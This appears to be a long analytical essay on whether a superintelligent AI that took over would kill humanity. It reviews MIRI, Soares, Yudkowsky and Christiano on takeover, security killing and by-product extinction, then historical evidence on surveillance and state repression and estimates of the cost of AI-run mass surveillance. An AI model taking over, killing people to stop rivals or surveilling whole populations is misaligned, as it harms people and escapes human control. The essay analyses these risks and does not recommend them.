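This version of the argument is more careful, because it applies only if an easy way exists. MIRI thinks one would exist, largely because a superintelligence would be so fast. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never stop working. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although physical experiments would slow them down. But the same speed would help with surveillance, because such minds would have ten thousand years of thinking time to notice a plot that took people a year.

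*A critique of MIRI's The Problem* argues that a superintelligence could see people as a threat without eliminating them. People build fences instead of killing every large animal, sign treaties instead of destroying every adversary, and develop vaccines instead of eliminating every organism that carries disease. A superintelligence could likewise contain people, redirect what they do, or limit particular abilities. The critique also argues that any AI able to keep improving itself must become wise enough to value humanity. That is much harder to believe, but the argument that threats can be managed without killing doesn't depend on it.

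The comparison with vaccines works against the critique, though. People used a vaccine to exterminate smallpox, which they had no use for and no wish to keep. They tolerate large animals partly because fences work and partly because many people like having the animals around. Fences show that containment can be good enough for someone who wants the contained animals to survive, but Soares and MIRI are describing an AI that has no wish to keep humans around.

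MIRI remarks that a slightly smarter tiger would realise that killing its trainer would end the threat of the whip. The critique's better reply is that a much smarter tiger would also realise that the trainer brings its food. Similarly, an AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason to keep them alive, until it had enough robots to run everything itself.

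#### The book's version

Yudkowsky and Soares brought their case to a wider audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains the danger by comparing people to orangutans. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, but people still destroy their forests to use the land for other things. Soares made a similar argument in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). If AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own purposes, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect."

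Yudkowsky also still makes the security argument. *Forget woke chatbots*, a report on his interview with the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, quotes him as saying that something very powerful and indifferent tends to kill people "on purpose or as a side effect". It would kill on purpose to stop people from building competing systems. Showing that an AI could easily monitor everyone would weaken the case for deliberate killing, but not the case for killing as a side effect. The cost of telling threats from non-threats therefore matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares's overall case than Soares's footnote about monitoring might suggest.

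Yudkowsky and Soares's case requires the AI to have almost no regard for people, which they defend in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online answer that accompanies their book. They suppose that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including a slight one for free people getting what they want. It might then devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to people. They think even this would probably go wrong, because the AI's other preferences would distort how it treated people. People who care about nature might still remove agonising parasites and child-killing mosquitoes from it if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly alter people.

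They also list ways the AI could misunderstand what it means for people to get what they want. It could grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It could hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that all living things count almost as much as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

These are good reasons to doubt that an AI's slight preference would give people a good future, but weaker reasons to expect the AI to kill everyone. In several of the examples people are still alive, though they may be miserable, altered or running as software. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a small enclosure of happy humans seems unlikely to them, but an AI that kept unhappy humans in an enclosure would also not have chosen to kill everyone.

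#### Would it fear people or its own successors?

One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* argues, against Soares, that the system most likely to threaten a superintelligence would be one it had made itself, because it could build the next superintelligence far better than people can. Its main worry should therefore be whether its successors will share its goals, which is the same alignment problem that people have with AI now. People working without help from other superintelligences would be too far behind to compete, and killing them wouldn't solve that alignment problem.

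Another commenter answers that there can be more than one problem at a time. The first commenter replies that AIs built by people would matter only if there were a limit to intelligence not far above the human level. In that case, the first superintelligence could not pull far ahead, and a later one could catch up. Without such a limit, the first superintelligence would be out of reach before people had finished building a rival.

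The objection is convincing for an AI that already has a long lead, but just after a takeover, people might not need much time to produce a rival. They would still have some of their chips and research, and perhaps a copy of the AI from a few weeks earlier. A rival could also do serious damage without being as capable as the first AI. An AI worried about its successors might put off building them, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests the first advanced AIs would. Its lead would then grow more slowly, and people would stay dangerous for longer.

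The timing is still a problem for Soares. People would be most able to build a dangerous rival soon after the takeover, when the AI might have few robots and factories of its own. An attempt to kill everyone would also be most likely to fail then. Later, killing everyone might be easy, but a rival built by people would matter much less. The security argument leads to extinction only if people are still dangerous when killing them becomes easy.

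Soares seems to expect such a period. In a footnote to his post, he says that the AI would take people apart to stop them from creating other AIs, even before it could turn their atoms into something more useful to it. He also expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would greatly shorten the gap between the takeover and the time when killing is easy.

### People die as a by-product

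In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano agrees that billions of people could well die after an AI takeover, but thinks the post gives the wrong explanation. By his estimates, a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by killing people and need almost no resources to guard against them, so it would matter little whether it could tell threats from non-threats.

An AI that developed its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. Christiano finds this more important and easier to believe than the AI blocking out the Sun. MIRI also says that machinery that copied itself exponentially could produce so much waste and heat that the Earth became uninhabitable within a few months. The deaths would be a bit like those from a dam that floods an inhabited valley. The builders don't need to know anything about the residents or want them dead,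 but they have to do something extra if they want the residents to survive.

The AI's choice differs from that of an army that can't identify its enemies. The army has to decide whether to attack the whole village, and if it does nothing, the villagers live. But if an AI industrialised the Earth, people would die even if it did nothing else. Perfect information about every person wouldn't save them, because the AI wouldn't be using it to decide anything.

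Saving people would require the AI to slow down slightly, build somewhere else, or shelter them from the effects. Christiano and Greenblatt estimate that this sacrifice would be tiny, so a weak motive could decide the matter either way. Some motives would count against saving people. Christiano mentions AIs that want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, are too impatient to accept any delay, or don't like humans very much.

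This view assumes that AIs would commonly have small motives to spare humans. Christiano thinks preferences form in a messy way, and an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He can't think of a plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident it wouldn't care at all. Another commenter points out that an AI might also have practical reasons to spare humans, such as trade, scientific interest, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond if it killed everyone.

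The motive would also have to take effect early. In the same discussion, Greenblatt lists the possibility that AIs won't think about some of the reasons for sparing people until it is too late. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise says that the intention to preserve humanity has to form while some of humanity is still left. If industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, an AI that came to care about people a year later would be too late to save them.

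Christiano makes an exception for weaker AIs, whose situation is closer to that of an army. Killing most people might be the easiest way for such an AI to win a conflict, and it might struggle to make sure people weren't a threat except by killing them. It might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. He therefore accepts something like Soares's security argument for the takeover itself, but not for an AI that has been in control for some time.

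In his replies under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains that he meant to describe only an AI that is utterly indifferent to people. He acknowledges that the case for human extinction also needs an argument that AIs won't care about people, which he doesn't try to make in any depth in the post. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

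Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as killing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them. He also finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt doesn't count it as killing if an AI preserves everyone's brains and revives them later. Soares and Greenblatt could therefore expect the same events and still disagree about whether everyone would die.

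### Where the views part

The disagreements about what AIs will care about are hard to settle in advance, but four others are at least partly questions of fact:

- Did states that learned more about their populations kill fewer people, or did they only choose their victims differently? Kalyvas's cases suggest that information makes violence more selective, but a selective campaign can still kill a very large number of people.
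- How much would it take to watch everyone well enough to stop a rival AI, and which threats would remain? Soares expects people to subvert the system. The commenter who proposed AI police expects guarding people to take less than feeding them.
- How easily could an AI kill everyone, and how soon after taking over? Soares's security argument needs killing to become easy before people stop being dangerous.
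- How much would an AI have to give up to keep people alive? Christiano's argument depends on this being so little that even a weak motive, or a modest payment from someone else, would cover it.

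## Whether better information has made state violence narrower or smaller

A state that learns more about its population might choose its victims more carefully or kill fewer people, and either can happen without the other. Suppose an army kills 100 people in a month, 10 of them individually chosen. If better information lets it stop shelling some villages, it might kill the same 10 individuals and only 30 others. The targeted share rises from 10% to 25%, and the total falls to 40. But the army might keep shelling and use the information to find and kill more of its enemies. If it kills 30 chosen individuals and 90 others, the targeted share is again 25%, but the total rises to 120.

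Researchers have learned much more about the share than about the total.

### Internet access and killing in Syria

The shares in that example are close to real ones from the Syrian civil war. The government controlled internet access province by province, and the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared each province's access with the way the government killed people there. In an early talk on the results, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full access, and fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

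The published study, *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020), finds the same pattern. It uses written records of killings, which a computer program trained on examples sorted into targeted and untargeted. More internet access went with more targeted killing, and less access with more untargeted killing. Gohdes argues that a government can learn who its opponents are by watching what people do online. Cutting the connection makes it harder for opponents to organise but also deprives the government of that information.

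One objection is that government control of an area could explain both its internet access and the targeted killing there. Damascus and Latakia stayed largely connected, while shutdowns were more frequent in areas the opposition held, according to *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020). A government that holds a town can send police to someone's door, but if it has lost the town, it may only be able to bomb it. Gohdes also suggested that access might partly be a reward for supporters, in an interview for *Syria* (Myers West, 2015), an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

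Gohdes's theory, unlike an explanation based on control alone, predicts that online information should help most in areas the government only partly controls, because it has fewer informers there. But even a comparison of areas under similar control could mislead, because the government decides when to cut the connection. Dyer and her co-authors conclude that it did so deliberately during offensives that killed indiscriminately. In those cases, the government chose indiscriminate violence before it gave up the information.

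The evidence on the total number killed has the same weakness. Myers West reports that Syrian government killings rose sharply just before and during nationwide internet shutdowns between March 2011 and September 2013. A lack of online information can't explain the killings before a shutdown, but a planned offensive could explain both the killings and the shutdown. According to a summary by CPH Tech Policy Brief, Gohdes's 2023 book, *Repression in the Digital Age*, finds that nationwide disruptions around the world are associated with more state repression. This association is useful for predicting violence, but it doesn't show how many people those governments would have killed if they had left the internet on.

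Blackouts also make killings harder to count. After Iran cut off the internet during protests in November 2019, Amnesty International took six months to identify details of just over 300 people killed by government forces, far more than early press counts. If killings are undercounted during blackouts, the true rise is larger than the recorded one. Blackouts could also distort the targeted share of killings, because a record with few details may not show whether the killers were looking for that person.

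The Syrian data are fairly good evidence that targeted killing and internet access are positively correlated. They are weaker evidence that information caused the targeting, and they can't establish that better information saved lives overall.

### What surveillance replaced in China

China provides a cleaner comparison because the government introduced the same surveillance system in different counties at different times. The Golden Shield Project began with population databases, internet monitoring, and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. A second phase added street cameras, which later got facial recognition.

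*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) estimates the effects using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counties that got the surveillance system with the change over the same years in counties that did not. If security spending rose by 30 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, the method would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to surveillance. This removes the influence of permanent differences between counties and of anything that affected all of them equally. The estimate would be biased if the two groups were already on different trends, so Xu checked that their earlier trends were similar.

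From the comparison, Xu estimated that counties that had completed the first phase spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending in the previous year, gave 3.6 percent. Under certain assumptions the true effect lies between the two. The spending figures exclude most of the cost of the surveillance system itself, which the central government paid.

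Xu measured arrests using a list of political prisoners that draws on human rights organisations and has 4,531 usable entries from 2006 to 2017. Counties in the camera programme detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. The average for all counties was only 0.13, so this is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to roughly 60 extra prisoners a year across the programme's 660 or so counties. The result held when Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where political arrests were most common, although one of the two estimates fell by half.

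The list omits anyone whose detention never became public, and security budgets also pay for catching ordinary criminals. The counties' arrest rates had converged by 2017. Xu suggests this may be because officials had already arrested most of the dissidents they wanted, or because people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the programme was partly meant to show them how.

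The size of the increase matters less here than what the surveillance replaced. In Xu's theory, a government that can't tell radicals from moderates has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with welfare and public services. Moderates then stay home, and radicals struggle to organise a protest without them. Once the government can find the radicals, it can jail them and spend less on everyone else.

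The spending data fit this account. After the first phase, camera counties spent on average about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than the comparison implied. They also had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds. Welfare spending and bed numbers still grew, but more slowly. Xu also cites a 4.7 percent shortfall in grain production, which is less convincing because the cameras went up mainly in cities, which tend to spread over farmland.

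China was not massacring people in these counties before it had cameras there. Xu argues that stable dictatorships rarely use large-scale indiscriminate repression, because it damages the economy and can turn the public and the elite against them. Better information led the government to arrest a few people instead of providing benefits to everyone, so repression became more selective and also increased.

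The result can differ when a state starts with mass repression. Xu cites Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon's comparison of communist Bulgaria with Iraq under the Ba'th party. In Bulgaria, the security service learned enough about individuals to replace mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression. This is the best example in these studies of information making repression both narrower and smaller, though one country's history can't rule out other causes.

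Information can also let a government punish very large numbers of people individually. In 2004 the Venezuelan government obtained a list of several million voters who had tried to remove Hugo Chávez from office, and distributed it through the bureaucracy in a simple computer program. Xu reports that the earnings of voters identified as opponents fell by 5 percent, a punishment mild enough to apply to all of them.

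### Why easier prevention can mean more repression

China's experience fits a more general argument. Phones and social media make it easier both to organise a protest and to find the organisers. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, analyse a game-theoretic model in which technology has both effects. They conclude that better technology leads to more preventive repression, meaning action against possible opponents before they have organised or done anything, and makes it more likely to work.

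A much simpler game shows why. Suppose the opposition chooses how much effort, e, to put into organising, and the government chooses how much prevention, p, to use. The chance of a successful mobilisation is e(1 − p). Effort costs the opposition de²/2, and prevention costs the government gp²/2, so d is the price of dissent and g is the price of prevention. If each side values a mobilisation at 1, their best choices are:

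e = (1 − p)/d

p = e/g

Solving these together gives p = 1/(1 + dg). Prevention therefore rises when dissent becomes easier, because the opposition does more of it and the government has more to prevent. Prevention also rises directly when it becomes easier for the government.

| Price of dissent | Price of prevention | Opposition effort | Prevention | Chance of mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
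| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When both prices halve, the opposition tries harder but is less likely to succeed, and prevention more than doubles. If only the price of dissent falls, the government always represses more, but the risk it faces can rise or fall. At either price of prevention in the table, halving the price of dissent from 2 to 1 makes mobilisation more likely. But halving it again from the last row, to 0.5, would raise prevention to 0.67 and lower the chance of mobilisation to 0.22.

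This doesn't mean that governments kill more people. Dragu and Lupu explain in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) that governments tend to use mass killing and torture against people who have already mobilised. If a government stops an opposition from forming, it may never end up shooting at a crowd. Killings could then fall while the government watches, threatens or jails more people, so counting only deaths would make it seem less repressive.

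Some of surveillance's effect may not involve force. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that people in China follow rules more when they know that cameras and other people are watching them. The effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and reconsider how likely they are to face consequences. A government that relied on people's fear of being watched might eventually have to punish more of them to maintain it.

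### How many people a well-informed dictator would eliminate

Unlike these studies, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) includes a ruler who considers removing a large part of the population. It argues that a dictator with poor information may knowingly kill harmless people, even if he is perfectly rational and takes no pleasure in it. An earlier version, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), sets out the full model and applies it to Stalin.

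In the model, a share α of the population are enemies, and a revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a share θ of the remaining population. The secret police label each person an enemy or harmless, and each label is correct with probability ρ. The dictator can't see who the real enemies are, so he eliminates people labeled enemies until the share of real enemies falls to θ. "Eliminate" covers prison and exile as well as execution.

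The proportion of labelled people who are real enemies is

q = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

If the dictator eliminates a share m of the population, α − qm enemies remain among 1 − m people. Setting that proportion equal to θ gives

m = (α − θ) / (q − θ)

Suppose 10 percent of people are enemies and the dictator can tolerate 5 percent. The formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of the police | Labelled people who are enemies | Population eliminated | Harmless people eliminated, as a share of the population |
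|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.3% | 0 |

Better information reduces both the share of victims who are harmless and the total number of victims here. At 80 percent accuracy, the dictator eliminates nearly twice as many people as there are enemies, and more than two-thirds of his victims are harmless. With perfect information he makes no mistakes, but he still eliminates 5.3 percent of the population. The 2007 text gives this minimum as α − θ, or 5 percent, but its formula gives (α − θ)/(1 − θ), which is slightly higher because eliminating people also shrinks the population.

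This holds only once the dictator has chosen repression. He could instead hold elections and try to win them with more popular policies. Better information makes repression more attractive by comparison, because he has to eliminate fewer people to be safe. A dictator might therefore hold elections and eliminate nobody if his police are incompetent, but eliminate one person in twenty if they are excellent. The Chinese officials Xu studied faced a milder version of this choice, since they could provide services to everyone or imprison a few people.

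The model also takes the number of enemies as given. A real dictator decides who counts as an enemy, and more information can give him more reasons to count people as enemies.

### Stalin's files and radio stations

Gregory and his co-authors compare the model with three campaigns against ordinary Soviet citizens, using secret police archives:

| Campaign | Main targets | Executed | Imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
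| First months of dekulakization, 1930 | Better-off peasants | 18,000 | 47,000 |
| Mass operations, 1937–38 | "Anti-Soviet elements" of many kinds | 387,000 | 381,000 |
| National operations, 1937–38 | Poles, Germans and other minorities | 247,000 | 97,000 |

In 1930 the Soviet police could identify their targets fairly easily by how much land and livestock they owned. They executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested, and officials sometimes investigated complaints from peasants who said they were too poor to count as kulaks. By 1937 the police had far more information. They had around 500,000 informants, and by the end of the decade 50 million people carried internal passports listing their background and nationality. But Gregory and colleagues judge that the information was worse, because the official description of an enemy had become so vague. The police executed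 or imprisoned 85 percent of the people they arrested. Stalin told party members that a purge would achieve its goal even if only 5 percent of the people it killed were real enemies.

This fits the prediction that poor information leads to more killing of harmless people. But three campaigns in one country are a weak test of a model with three adjustable quantities, especially when its creators judged those quantities after the fact. The model also predicts that a more secure dictator eliminates fewer people, and Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930. To explain why the 1937 campaign was larger, they have to assume that worse information and more perceived enemies outweighed his greater security. Their count for 1930 also leaves out deportations, which affected about 100,000 families by May and over half a million by 1932.

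The way the police gathered information in 1937 also produced new suspects. Interrogators tortured people until they named accomplices, often friends or casual acquaintances, and then arrested the accomplices. Local officers competed to exceed their quotas because they might become victims themselves if they seemed lenient. Some chose victims whose apartments they wanted. The police collected more information this way, but it didn't necessarily help them find real opponents.

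The national operations are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that information protects people. Gregory and his co-authors rate the police's information about these victims as extremely good, because passports, work records and the census listed nationality, which made members of the targeted groups easy to find. An officer told one Pole that the police had nothing against him but that he had to sign a confession because of his nationality. In the model, such a victim is a correctly identified enemy. Scholars of civil war would call this indiscriminate violence, because the police punished people for belonging to a group.

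Even those records didn't stop careless or dishonest arrests. In the Perm region, police arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, and a later investigation found that only 390 were German.

*Transmitting Terror* finds that better communication made Soviet repression larger and less accurate. Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026) compared radio reception with arrests in 717 counties between 1920 and 1940. Soil and terrain affect long-wave signals, but Soviet planners had assumed the same average ground conditions everywhere, so some places got a better signal than others largely by accident. They used this variation to separate the effect of radio from other differences between counties. Kanskii county had much better reception than neighbouring Krasnoyarskii, and their populations were almost equal. Kanskii recorded 254 cases of repression and Krasnoyarskii recorded 64.

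Across all counties, a one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal, a typical difference between places, was associated with about 40 percent more arrests. It also raised the proportion of arrested people who were executed by about a fifth. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that radio accounted for 150,000 to 200,000 of roughly 725,000 executions. In areas with good reception, courts and police released fewer people at sentencing, and later reviews overturned more of the sentences.

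The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The paper gives the effect on arrests as 0.0081 log points per decibel, which would mean only about 3.5 percent more arrests for one standard deviation. A value of 0.081 would give the 40 percent increase, so the printed figure may have an extra zero. But even that value means only about 8 percent more arrests per decibel, which is hard to reconcile with the 65 percent more overturned sentences the paper also links to a single decibel. Later reviews are also an imperfect measure of innocence, since the Soviet and Russian governments had political reasons for clearing some victims and not others.

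Radio carried information outwards from Moscow and gave the police no direct information about particular people. Broadcasts warned listeners about saboteurs and encouraged them to cooperate with the police, which could easily have produced more denunciations without making them more accurate. Radio may also have put more pressure on local officers. Areas with good reception had 30 percent fewer local recruits to the secret police and more than twice as many purged officers. An officer who feared the next purge had good reason to convict someone whether or not the evidence was good.

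Digital surveillance can also help rulers watch their own agents. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from the Population Studies and Training Center, describes Han Zhang's argument that cameras and online monitoring don't stop protests by themselves. Local police and neighbourhood workers have to act on the information, and rulers used to have little idea whether they were patrolling and reporting. Closer supervision may make these agents more diligent. Whether it also makes them more accurate depends on what their superiors reward, which under Stalin was arrests.

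### What carries over to a superintelligence

All these governments needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and none could easily kill everyone, which limits how far the encouraging results apply. In the Stalin model, better information reduces the total number killed only because the dictator loses a worker or has to pay for the killing each time he eliminates someone. He therefore stops as soon as he is safe. Without those losses, he would have no reason to stop there, and if each living person used up something he wanted, he would have a reason to continue.

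A superintelligence might also tolerate far fewer enemies than a dictator can, because overthrowing a government usually takes a crowd, while a few people with the right equipment might be enough to build a rival superintelligence. If so, its main problem would be the enemies its surveillance misses. In the earlier example, if police with 90 percent accuracy killed everyone they labelled an enemy, 1.2 percent of the survivors would still be enemies. Killing more people at random wouldn't lower that percentage until almost nobody was left. A dictator who couldn't accept 1.2 percent would have to get better information, control people some other way, or kill everyone.

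Very accurate information could get an agent out of this position. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are dangerous, and a superintelligence classifies each person correctly 99.99 percent of the time. If it killed everyone it classified as dangerous, it would kill about 808,000 people, 99 percent of them harmless, and probably miss one dangerous person. More than 99.9 percent of humanity would survive this massacre. Whether the agent then killed the rest would depend on how much harm anyone it missed could do.

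A superintelligence might not need to kill even the people who are dangerous to it. Chinese police could stop a petitioner at the station because the system alerted them to the ticket in time. Stalin's government had much less control over people after it punished them. By 1937, prisoners from the 1930 campaign were finishing their sentences, and embittered deported peasants were slipping back to their villages. Former kulaks were among the first people listed for execution in the new orders. An agent that could watch people continuously and step in at the last moment would have less reason to kill them in advance. This seems to be the strongest argument for survival in the historical evidence, though it assumes that a dangerous plan would become visible in time to stop it.

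Some of the worst causes of misdirected killing might also disappear. A superintelligence could use its own machines instead of frightened officers with quotas to fill, and it wouldn't need to torture people for names. But without human agents, nobody could delay or quietly ignore its orders if it decided that everyone was a threat.

Good surveillance would make it less risky for a superintelligence to leave people alive, but it would also make killing everyone less risky. The Soviet police used passports and census records to find Poles and Germans, regardless of what those people had done. A superintelligence could use its cameras and records in the same way to find survivors in hiding.

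## What watching everyone would cost and what it would leave undone

Governments that tried to watch whole populations have needed huge numbers of people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the archive that holds its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so about one person in 57 worked for the Stasi. At that ratio, watching the world's 8.2 billion people would take about 144 million watchers. The Stasi opened mail, eavesdropped on critics and secretly broke into their apartments, but it couldn't stop the protests of 1989, and in January 1990 a crowd stormed its headquarters.

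The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how machines could do most of this work in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technologies that might let a few people destroy civilisation. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the device off only in places that have their own sensors. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

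The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its cost. Bostrom expects the price of cameras, data transmission, storage and computing to keep falling, but he doesn't price the parts separately. China may already have been spending that much per person on public security in 2019, but it did not get anything close to Bostrom's system. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese estimate of $198.5 billion for that year, or about $140 for each of China's 1.4 billion people.

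### How much labour China still uses

China has far better technology than East Germany had, but it uses almost as many informers relative to its population. The political scientist Minxin Pei told China Leadership Monitor that ordinary informants probably make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. That excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit. About 1.2 percent of East Germans were Stasi collaborators.

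China's main reduction in surveillance staff has been in secret police. Its domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), but would have 8.4 million at the Stasi's ratio of officers to population. Pei attributes the difference mainly to the Communist Party's organisation, which lets it hand surveillance work to universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. Most of its informants are unpaid.

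China also divides nearly all residential areas into grids, usually of no more than a few hundred households. Grid workers patrol them, keep records on residents and check on people the authorities consider a problem. *Serving the People by Controlling Them* (Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey, 2025) reports that more than 4.5 million grid workers enforced quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* (2023) gives a much lower figure, 1.4 million at full staffing. The higher figure fits the Beijing district that Grünberg and colleagues examine, where about 4,500 grid workers for 1.3 million residents would mean about 4.8 million nationally. Pay for the district's grid workers came to 133 yuan per resident per year, a little under $20, which also covered settling disputes and delivering public services.

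Pei thinks human watchers are still necessary because the technology misses a lot. It mostly records what people do in public, and they can wear masks or leave their phones at home. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one target. China's two main blacklists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, so assigning five watchers to each would take 36 to 64 million watchers. Pei estimates that another 1 percent of the population could overwhelm the system by turning to protest or other disruptive activity.

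Some of this labour looks easy to replace. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a censorship office at the social media company Sina Weibo in 2013, where each censor was supposed to review 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds. By 2019 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had more than 3,000 censors in one city. A language model could do most of that reading.

### The price of reading everything people say

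An older estimate is that people speak about 16,000 words a day. That is about 21,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. At ten cents per million tokens, processing one person's speech for a year would cost $0.77, and processing everyone's would cost $6.3 billion.

Newer figures change both the word count and the price. *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 11,950 words a day for men and 13,349 for women, based on audio recordings of 2,197 people. Matthias Mehl, one of the researchers, gives an overall average of about 12,700 in the University of Arizona's *Are we talking less?* He also found that the daily count fell by 338 words a year from 2005 to 2019. Individuals ranged from under 100 words a day to over 120,000, and the study's 22 samples can't represent the whole world very precisely.

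A cheap model costs more than ten cents per million input tokens. OpenAI has charged $0.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna since July 30, 2026 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

| Inputs | Words per day | Price per million tokens | One person for a year | 8.2 billion people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older word count, ten-cent price | 16,000 | $0.10 | $0.77 | $6.3 billion |
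| Newer word count, Luna's current price | 12,700 | $0.20 | $1.22 | $10 billion |
| Newer word count, Luna's price before July 30 | 12,700 | $1.00 | $6.08 | $50 billion |

Ten billion dollars is less than a ten-thousandth of world output. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent five weeks after announcing the model, so the true cost could be higher or lower than the price suggests. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. Competition may therefore explain some of the cut.

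Reading each day's speech separately would also miss plans that develop over months. Luna costs $0.02 per million tokens for text it has already processed and stored. If that discount applied, rereading everyone's previous 30 days every day would add about $30 billion a year.

Pictures would take much more computation. Suppose a camera sends one image per second for 16 waking hours a day, and each image takes 250 tokens. At Luna's price, processing them would cost about $1,050 per person per year, or $8.6 trillion for everyone, around 7 percent of world output. One image per minute would cost about $144 billion, but could miss actions that take less than a minute.

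This doesn't include the cost of the sensors. Giving everyone in the world a $50 device that lasted five years would cost $82 billion a year, eight times as much as reading the speech the devices recorded. Someone would also have to transcribe the audio, transmit and store the data, and maintain the equipment. Pei points out that even facial recognition cameras need constant cleaning. Many people also live without internet access or spend time in places with no devices.

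"Nearly free" therefore fairly describes reading speech, but not yet seeing everything. Seeing everything might become nearly free for a superintelligence with an economy a thousand times larger than today's, since even the $8.6 trillion for one image per second would be less than a ten-thousandth of its output.

### What cheaper computation does not solve

To act only on threats, a superintelligence would have to observe what people do, infer what they intend, predict who will become a threat, and stop them in time. Computation makes some of these tasks much easier than others.

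Sensing depends on physical equipment. Better software can get more out of each camera, but it can't show what happens in a cellar without one. An agent with robot factories could make sensors in enormous numbers, so the need for equipment would probably delay its watching everyone rather than prevent it. The agent could also use Bostrom's rule and investigate anyone who disappeared from view. It would then only need to notice that someone was missing, which is much easier than covering every forest and basement.

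More computation should help most with inferring intent. Law describes an "authoritarian data problem" in Chinese censorship: people who fear punishment censor themselves or use puns and coded language, so the censors' software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. In 2022, protesters against China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

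This is a serious problem for software that learns from examples of forbidden posts, but less serious for a system that can work out what an unfamiliar joke means from who is telling it, to whom, and what happened that morning. No amount of computation can recover a thought that someone never expresses, so a person acting alone could keep a plan secret for a long time, though a group would have to communicate somehow.

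Predicting who will become a threat is harder still, because the person may not have decided yet. China Leadership Monitor reports 17 mass attacks in China in 2024, the most in any year since 2000. If each had one attacker, that would be about one person in 80 million. A study of such attacks found that 90 percent of the perpetrators were men, many were under 30 or in their early fifties, and they were often poor or socially isolated. Millions of harmless people fit this description. More data would narrow the group, but some attacks may depend on an argument or job loss that hasn't happened yet.

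Even a very accurate test would flag many harmless people. Suppose that 10,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people are threats and that a test is wrong once in 100,000 cases. It would flag nearly all of the threats but also about 82,000 harmless people, so only about 11 percent of those flagged would be dangerous. If the superintelligence ran the test every day and the mistakes were independent, it would flag harmless people about 30 million times a year.

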